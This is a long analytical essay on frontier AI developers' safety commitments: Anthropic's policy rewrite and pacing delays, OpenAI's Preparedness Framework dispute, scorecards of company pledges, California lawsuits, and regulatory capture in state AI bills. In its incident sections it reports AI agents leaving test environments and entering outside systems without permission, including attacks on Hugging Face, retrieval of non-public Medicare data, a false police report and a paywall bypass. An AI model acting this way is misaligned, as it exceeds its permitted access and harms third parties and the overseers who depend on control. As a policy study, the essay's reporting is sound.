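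- an internal team better at breaking its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward program combined
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert

Anthropic had already finished some of this work. It launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached its goal for testing safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to attack its own safeguards and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September. The comparison covered only the safeguards against biological weapons, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic can find weaknesses in other areas. The measures are useful, but the policy sets no deadline for completing them once the company meets the threshold, and research can continue at full speed in the meantime.

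Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay did not clearly apply. The first applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. METR could not tell whether Anthropic was pulling ahead, and OpenAI and Google were close behind or level with it on many tests. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk, and Anthropic could hardly have claimed that after the summer's escapes.

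The old policy, version 2.2, had an almost identical threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, but crossing it would have required Anthropic to keep the risk acceptable or stop, unless it used the exception for careless rivals and pressed the government to act. Anthropic might well have used the exception, but it would have had to do so openly, and journalists could have reported a broken or suspended promise. In November, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications".

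The announcement does support one argument for the rewrite, that milder consequences should make a company more willing to admit it has crossed a threshold. In February, under the old rules, Anthropic decided that it had not reached a threshold, though it could barely rule this out. In November, under the new rules, it declared, based only on expectations, that it had met a higher one. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was then nine days from its stock-market listing and could have faced lawsuits for hiding an important risk.

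### What Anthropic did next

Twenty days after the announcement, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and said Anthropic would take first steps on its own.

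One step Anthropic is taking is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

The difference is large. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, has doubled its rate of progress, and makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait stretches each cycle to 134 days, which lowers the rate from 2 to about 1.8 times the original rate. A 60-day wait would lower it to about 1.3 times, and a 90-day wait to about 1.1. The true effects would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

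The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought, after reading the second essay, that he should have written 85 instead of 50. Häggström assumes that the edge is near and that stopping is possible, and Amodei disputes at least that stopping is possible. But Häggström is right that 14 days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model.

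Anthropic also announced a longer delay, which reporters described differently. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, particularly against unauthorized hacking. Eadicicco (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh described a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January.

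Which of these is delayed matters a great deal for the danger that the threshold concerns, because automated research happens inside the company. A model that customers cannot buy may still speed up the work on its successor, while delaying pretraining slows that work directly. If Parekh's account is right, Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI did with its eleven-day pause in the autumn, and did so without the pressure of a newly reported escape. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

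These steps went further than Anthropic's policy required. That is some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, but it also means the slowdown did not come from the framework. Amodei chose the length of the delay and said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

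On 2 December, two days after the essay, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. That version contains neither the waiting period nor the delay, so the company can end both without amending the policy.

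## How far developers have kept their safety commitments

Whether a company has kept a safety commitment can depend on the standard used. One standard is whether the company did what the commitment's words require, and another is whether it achieved the commitment's purpose. A third is whether it made any changes openly and before the commitment applied, so that nobody relied on a promise the company had given up.

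In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have used these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

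Whether OpenAI kept to the wording of its commitment is disputed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI has a better case that it kept to the commitment's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long has little opportunity to sabotage anything. But the company had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI did badly at changing its rule openly. If it had published its clarification a month earlier, critics could have attacked the rule but not accused the company of breaking it.

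| Conduct | Did it meet the words? | Did it meet the purpose? | Did the company openly change the rule first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without the extra safeguards | Disputed | Only if the model could not work alone for long | No |
| Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | Yes, because the policy allowed revisions | No | Yes |

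Anthropic broke a promise by running tests late, although the delay made no one less safe. The company broke no rule when it dropped its pause commitment, but this removed a protection that some people had counted on. Outsiders cannot plan around a company's rules if it changes them whenever they become inconvenient, even if it is honest and announces every change.

### Promises to the White House

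In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated content traceable, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

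The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets only the relevant staff access its model weights. The team wrote these indicators because the commitments were vague. Two researchers separately scored each company, giving a point where they found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors.

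The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13.

Companies did best on making AI-generated content traceable, averaging 92 percent. Many received those points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

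The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. They scored 16 companies on three indicators for this commitment, so there were 48 possible points. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have earned at most two points each, or 21 percent of the total.

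Some of the results match the companies' commercial interests. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The low score for securing model weights doesn't fit this pattern, since companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable asset from theft. They probably scored low more because they keep their security measures secret than because they neglect them.

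The study measures what companies disclose, not necessarily what they do. A company can get full credit for publishing a good policy even if it ignores it, and gets no points for guarding its weights well unless it says so publicly. The team also left out leaks and press reports, so a company did not lose points when a journalist exposed a broken promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because the companies may have planned to do these things anyway.

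### Grades for the frameworks

A company's record of keeping promises also depends on how much it promised. A developer that keeps seven of ten precise promises has a worse record than one that makes only two vague promises and keeps both, though the second may have done much less for safety.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded what 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

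A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. That weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to write stronger commitments. The gap was widest on governance, where companies could have borrowed practices from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

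Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. A company that says only that it may consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

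Their low scores partly reflect the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The team graded documents rather than conduct, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. The grades date from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and the four revisions that followed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. According to the institute's summary, the highest grade for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control, was a D+. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped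 their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the panel is not fully separate from the companies' critics. Because the experts considered no evidence after 3 June, their grades do not reflect the summer's escapes. They did notice a related weakness, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before, not after, its staff used it widely. OpenAI added a review at that stage later in the year, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

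### Whether companies that warn most score better

If a company's warnings reflect real concern, it should do more about safety than companies that warn less. The available scores partly support this.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) |
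| Meta | 67% | Fourth place |
| xAI | Did not sign | F, seventh place |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F, last place |

The last column shows averages on a scale where an A is worth 4, taken from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have often warned of catastrophe, did best on both measures. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken more mildly of "safety concerns", and his company did somewhat worse. Mistral, a French developer whose leaders play down the danger or dismiss it, came last.

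Musk is an exception to the pattern. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which nonprofits filed against five developers on 12 November, quotes his old warnings. In 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2023 he said it could destroy civilization. Yet the index's experts gave xAI a failing grade and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

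The index also favors companies that warn of danger, because it gives credit for a strategy to prevent losing control of AI, and a company that dismisses that danger has no reason to write one. But this cannot explain all of Anthropic's lead, since Anthropic also got the best grade on current harms, a B−, and warnings about extinction earn no credit in that category.

Size may also explain some of the differences. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members include Amazon and Microsoft as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Large developers can pay people to write and publish safety documents, whatever their executives believe.

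How loudly a company warned therefore predicts its rank better than chance would, but is a very poor guide to xAI's. A high rank also means little when the best company gets a C+. The experts considered leaders' statements an unreliable guide to safety practice. They found that what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public differed from how their companies did business and what they wanted from lawmakers.

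### Escaped agents and late notices

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside systems without permission. These incidents tested two things that published documents cannot show: whether companies notice their own failures, and how quickly they tell the people affected.

OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta states in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which he filed against OpenAI on 16 November, that the attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs during the preceding weeks that agents were leaving the test environment. He also alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran such tests with strict control and constant oversight.

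Hugging Face's report led OpenAI to search billions of earlier test and training runs, and it found that an agent had entered an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

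OpenAI reported the breach 83 days after it happened, by Australian dates. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The first delay was a failure to detect one run among billions, but OpenAI chose to wait the month after that. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The report it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and went to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

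The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His own government was not fast either, since his office heard about the breach only nine days after the email arrived. The damage seems to have been small, as OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information. If the agent had taken such records, the people in them would not have known for nearly three months.

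This case also shows that a disclosure score can reveal little about a company's conduct. In the White House study, OpenAI earned its point for sharing information with government because it had signed an agreement with an American agency. The delay in Australia did not break that agreement, but an agreement with one government is poor evidence that a company will promptly give bad news to another.

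Other developers' agents also misbehaved. According to the nonprofits' complaint, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded to Bonta's suit by arguing that he was targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it does not excuse OpenAI for waiting a month to write to Services Australia.

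The number of known incidents is a poor way to rank developers, because a company that searches billions of old runs will find more than a company that never looks. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the public treats that number only as evidence of guilt, other developers will have a reason not to count their own incidents.

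In response to the incidents, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and adopted safety cases. Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained another reason to introduce the AI safety law it plans for 2027. Most of these changes came after outsiders knew about the failures, so they are better evidence of how the company and the government respond to pressure than of whether developers keep their promises in private.

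It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its published Preparedness Framework, which did not require safeguards during development for models below the "critical" level. If the escaped agents ran on such models, OpenAI may have complied with the framework without achieving its aim of preventing severe harm.

### Complaints and lawsuits, but no ruling

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have found that a developer broke its published framework. The most direct way to get such a finding is through California's SB 53, in force since January. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation.

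In an early test of developers' safety commitments, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken an AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company adopts any safety plan it likes and may change it, but must not violate it or lie about it.

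A law of this kind can also discourage companies from making precise promises. A developer that promises 30 days of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after 29, but it could stop after a day if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's handling of such problems will matter elsewhere.

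Bonta sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims. The first page of his complaint cited laws older than SB 53, on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still become relevant, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on the violation of another law.

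A claim of deception avoids the problem of vague frameworks. To prove that OpenAI violated its framework, the state would have to identify the sentence the company broke, whereas to prove deception it has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. A company can mislead people while obeying every sentence of its policy, so the deception claim comes closer to testing whether OpenAI served the purpose of its promises.

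Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. These are one side's claims, and the suit was less than three weeks old in early December. The internal policies he means may differ from the framework OpenAI published. In September, a public interest law nonprofit separately sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

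The lack of a ruling is weak evidence that developers have kept their promises. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and investigators depend on the companies for much of the information they need. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reported Bonta's claim that OpenAI had repeatedly obstructed his office's investigations. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the state could not have checked whether OpenAI kept its promises, however precisely the framework stated them.

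## Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Even a developer that kept every safety promise would have a conflict of interest when advising lawmakers. A person has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgment about a question and they stand to gain from one of the answers. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one regardless of how she would rule. Legislators who cannot inspect an unreleased model similarly rely on its developer's judgment.

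*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that officials write without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a company's failed attempt to lobby for one.

Suppose a state is choosing a deadline for reporting dangerous AI incidents. A developer's engineers explain that they usually need ten days to trace the cause, and they hand over the records. This is expert advice that officials can check. If the state settles on 15 days and the developer is content, the two may simply agree. If the developer hires lobbyists to ask for 30 days while a consumer group asks for three, that is ordinary lobbying. It would be capture if the developer hid records showing that it usually understood an incident within a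 day, the state chose 90 days as a result, and people were harmed by dangers they could have avoided.

Critics can easily mistake a firm's honest agreement with a rule for capture, since the firm likes the rule in both cases. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that firms can gain from a strict rule that also makes their products safer. In their mathematical model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and specialist firms adapt it for particular uses. When a strong enough standard applied to both the developer and the specialists, both were better off than with no rule, because it committed each to investing in safety. Developers worried about AI's dangers could want a law for the same reason they might want a conditional pause.

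The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and a company's wishes is weak evidence of capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites his warning and tests one way capture might work, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The team analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI policy questions. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone. But anyone can read these comments, and a company that wanted to mislead officials might prefer a private meeting.

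### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler concluded in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that regulation generally "is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A government can, for example, keep out new competitors or hold back a substitute product, which companies cannot do for themselves. Economists had previously assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public and that the industry resists.

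One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found higher limits in states with many farm trucks. Limits were also higher where railroads carried freight over long distances, over which trucks were not yet much of a threat.

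A small group can win such contests because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule brings five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million people $2 each. The total gain and the total loss are both $500 million, but each company has a reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anybody will write to a legislator about $2.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal agencies, explained in 1983 how a rule that benefits a private group can also win public support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops closed for a day. Without the two groups ever having to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could share their profits with those politicians.

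The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies Yandle's idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. Large developers would then be the bootleggers. But a company like Anthropic could be both, since the same executives may fear a catastrophe and profit from a law meant to prevent it.

A law may be good even if bootleggers support it for profit. If Sunday drinking had been killing people, closing the shops might have saved lives. The commercial motive matters most when it changes how the rule is written. Baptists who cared only about reducing drinking would also have wanted the police to arrest the bootleggers, so a law that closed the shops but left the bootleggers alone would have been suspicious.

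Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially open to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold much of the power. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies' experts. High stakes make it hard to vote against anything called a safety rule, even a badly designed one. When there are few companies, each gets a large share of the gains from a favorable rule. Metcalf worries that captured rules would protect the leading developers and shut out smaller ones. The same conditions would also help the leading developers if they wanted no rules at all.

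### How companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, to ask experts what they had seen companies do. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the interviews don't include the companies' own accounts.

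Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and information management, such as withholding details about training data, in nine. Influence through the media and influence through the status of technology executives each came up in seven. The interviewees did not rank the channels by strength.

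Companies can set the agenda through voluntary safety policies. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments, which can become the starting point for legislation before anyone else proposes an alternative. Wei and colleagues cautioned that self-regulation can often be beneficial. Companies had also pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. That preference looks worse given Laufer and colleagues' model, in which weak rules that apply only to specialist firms can backfire.

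Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, and the other said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn enough that the first reason no longer holds. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

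*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work can become a means of influence. It compares this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has less fuel. A company says its tests are rigorous enough to trigger safeguards under its own policy, but also that the science of testing is too young to support strict laws. Both statements favor voluntary policies. The paper quotes OpenAI, which in 2023 called tests of risk and capability "nascent", and Amodei, who wrote during California's 2024 debate that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

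Amodei seems to have been right about the tests, since Anthropic's own thresholds later proved ambiguous. But lawmakers can write flexible laws instead of waiting for the science to mature, and a company can keep arguing for delay as long as the tests have flaws. Yew and Judge claim only that the safety work also helps companies avoid binding rules, not that it is useless or dishonest.

Broader counts of industry influence are harder to interpret. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit its patterns of capture in 100 articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international summits. Many of these patterns concern how companies influence public debate, so the total does not measure how many rules they influenced. An argument that regulation slows innovation may also be correct even if it serves the interests of the company making it.

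### Heavy rules against rivals, or light rules against strict ones

Critics accuse AI companies of seeking heavy rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and also light rules that prevent stricter ones. A company could do both in different places, but each accusation needs its own evidence.

In July 2026 David Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to attempts to label Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He argued that once a developer has published a model's weights, American firms can legally modify it and run it on their own computers without sending data to China. Two American firms, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

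In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller responded to Amodei's June proposal that the federal government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argued that only rich companies could pay for such tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not manage a complicated compliance program. He added that if the rules also held back open models, business customers would have to buy access from companies like Anthropic. Doescher (2026) suggested a motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

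Dickinson worries more generally that laws written for a new technology tend to protect the companies already selling it. He would rely mostly on older law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, which applies to everyone and which no AI company drafted for its own benefit. But that law usually takes effect after someone has been hurt, a serious drawback when the harm could be a mass-casualty attack.

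The second accusation comes mostly from people who want stricter rules. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the industry welcomed cooperation with government until California proposed binding requirements, and then much of it fought even a narrow bill. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic opposed that bill, SB 1047, but endorsed SB 53, a far weaker one.

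The two accusations predict different conduct:

| | Heavy rules to burden rivals | Light rules to forestall strict ones |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The company wants small developers included | The company accepts exemptions and seeks more |
| Enforcement | It wants licenses or costly tests that it can already pass | It wants fewer penalties and inspections |
| Open models | It wants limits that rivals' products cannot meet | It wants exceptions for its own open models |
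| State laws | It backs strict ones that hurt rivals | It wants a mild national law to override them |

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Such a law might burden rivals and might also set too low a standard.

An accusation of regulatory capture is useful only if evidence could count against it. If Anthropic's support for a bill proves that it wants to crush start-ups, and its opposition proves that it wants no rules, nothing the company does could clear it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued during the British AI summit of 2023 that not every safety rule is capture. At the time, even companies challenging the leaders were asking governments to act.

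Those who accuse AI developers of regulatory capture can have conflicts of interest too. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture when it suits their interests, and gave the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. A firm that invests in AI start-ups may be right that a law would hurt those start-ups, but its argument deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

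### What a $500 million exemption changes

Suppose a safety law costs every developer it covers, large or small, $20 million a year (an invented figure) for expenses such as testing staff, documentation and lawyers.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if only firms above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| $500 million | 4% | Nothing |
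| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the law costs the smallest firm a hundred times as much as the largest, relative to revenue. The largest firm might profit from the law. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it can recover the $20 million the law costs it by taking $40 million in sales from weakened rivals, which is only 0.4 percent of its revenue. Miller's suspicion is therefore reasonable for a law that covers every firm.

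With the exemption, the law slightly favors the smallest firm, because only its larger competitors have to pay. The accusation then applies mainly to firms just above the $500 million threshold. A developer that grows from $500 million to $510 million in revenue adds $10 million in sales but $20 million in costs. Such a firm could be a serious challenger to Anthropic, and that $20 million, about 4 percent of its revenue, might be most of its profit. Lawmakers could reduce the sudden increase in costs by phasing in the duties.

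An exemption based on revenue does not address the complaint about open models, because this version of the first accusation concerns what larger companies may release, not the cost of paperwork. If a law led Meta to stop publishing weights, an exempt start-up that relied on them would still lose its free model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei replied that the company had supported California's exemption for smaller developers and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to burden small developers. The point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that buys Claude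 is different from one that competes with it.

### What the companies asked of the states

SB 1047 was the strictest of the bills. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

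New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

| Bill and company | Position | Changes sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Anthropic | Withheld support at first; later said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | No enforcement before harm occurs; no new state agency | Legislators made several of the changes; Newsom vetoed the bill |
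| SB 1047, OpenAI | Opposed | Federal rules instead | Veto |
| SB 1047, Google and Meta | Opposed | Meta's allies wanted exceptions for open models | Veto |
| SB 53, Anthropic | Endorsed | An exemption for smaller firms | The law has one |
| SB 53, OpenAI | Did not endorse | Credit for complying with federal or European arrangements | The state may accept federal incident-reporting rules instead |
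| SB 53, Google | A trade group it funds opposed the bill | – | Newsom signed it |
| SB 53, Meta | Called it a step in the right direction | – | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, Anthropic | Criticized an early version; supported the final one | Less risk of large fines for small firms | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version |
| RAISE Act, OpenAI | Supported the final version | A national standard | The state law stands |
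| RAISE Act, Google and Meta | Industry groups that represent them opposed it | – | Hochul signed a softer version |

None of the four companies asked a state to impose heavier duties on small developers. Anthropic twice took the opposite position. It supported the exemption in SB 53, and in June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that New York's bill could impose large fines on smaller companies for minor violations. The first accusation therefore has little support in the case of these laws.

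Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted California's SB 1047 weakened or dropped. Lansing's contrast between the two California bills is fair, but it omits Anthropic's letter of August 2024, which said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other three companies did not go that far. Still, Anthropic gave this lukewarm approval only after legislators had removed much of what it disliked.

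Anthropic mainly asked California to punish companies for catastrophes, not for inadequate precautions. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. This is a serious argument against detailed rules. But a penalty after a disaster deters a company only if the company could pay it, and Anthropic has since admitted to investors that even insurers might not be able to. That admission supports enforcement before a disaster, which Anthropic had asked California to drop.

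OpenAI opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, arguing that one federal law would be better than fifty state laws. A company that operates nationwide does have to satisfy every state, and a model's dangers do not vary from state to state. But the argument was less persuasive because Congress was not about to pass a comparable law in 2024, so blocking the state bill meant having no such law for another year.

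Meta's objection was specific to open models. A developer that publishes weights cannot control how others change them, so liability for later misuse could make publishing too risky. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, asked for "discrete open-source exceptions" throughout SB 1047. Google had made a similar request of the European Union in 2021, and the final AI Act exempts some open-source systems. Open models help small firms and researchers compete, but nobody can recall published weights. A broad exception would therefore remove the duty from developers whose mistakes are hardest to correct. Yew and Judge add that "open" has no settled meaning, which lets companies argue for definitions that cover their own products.

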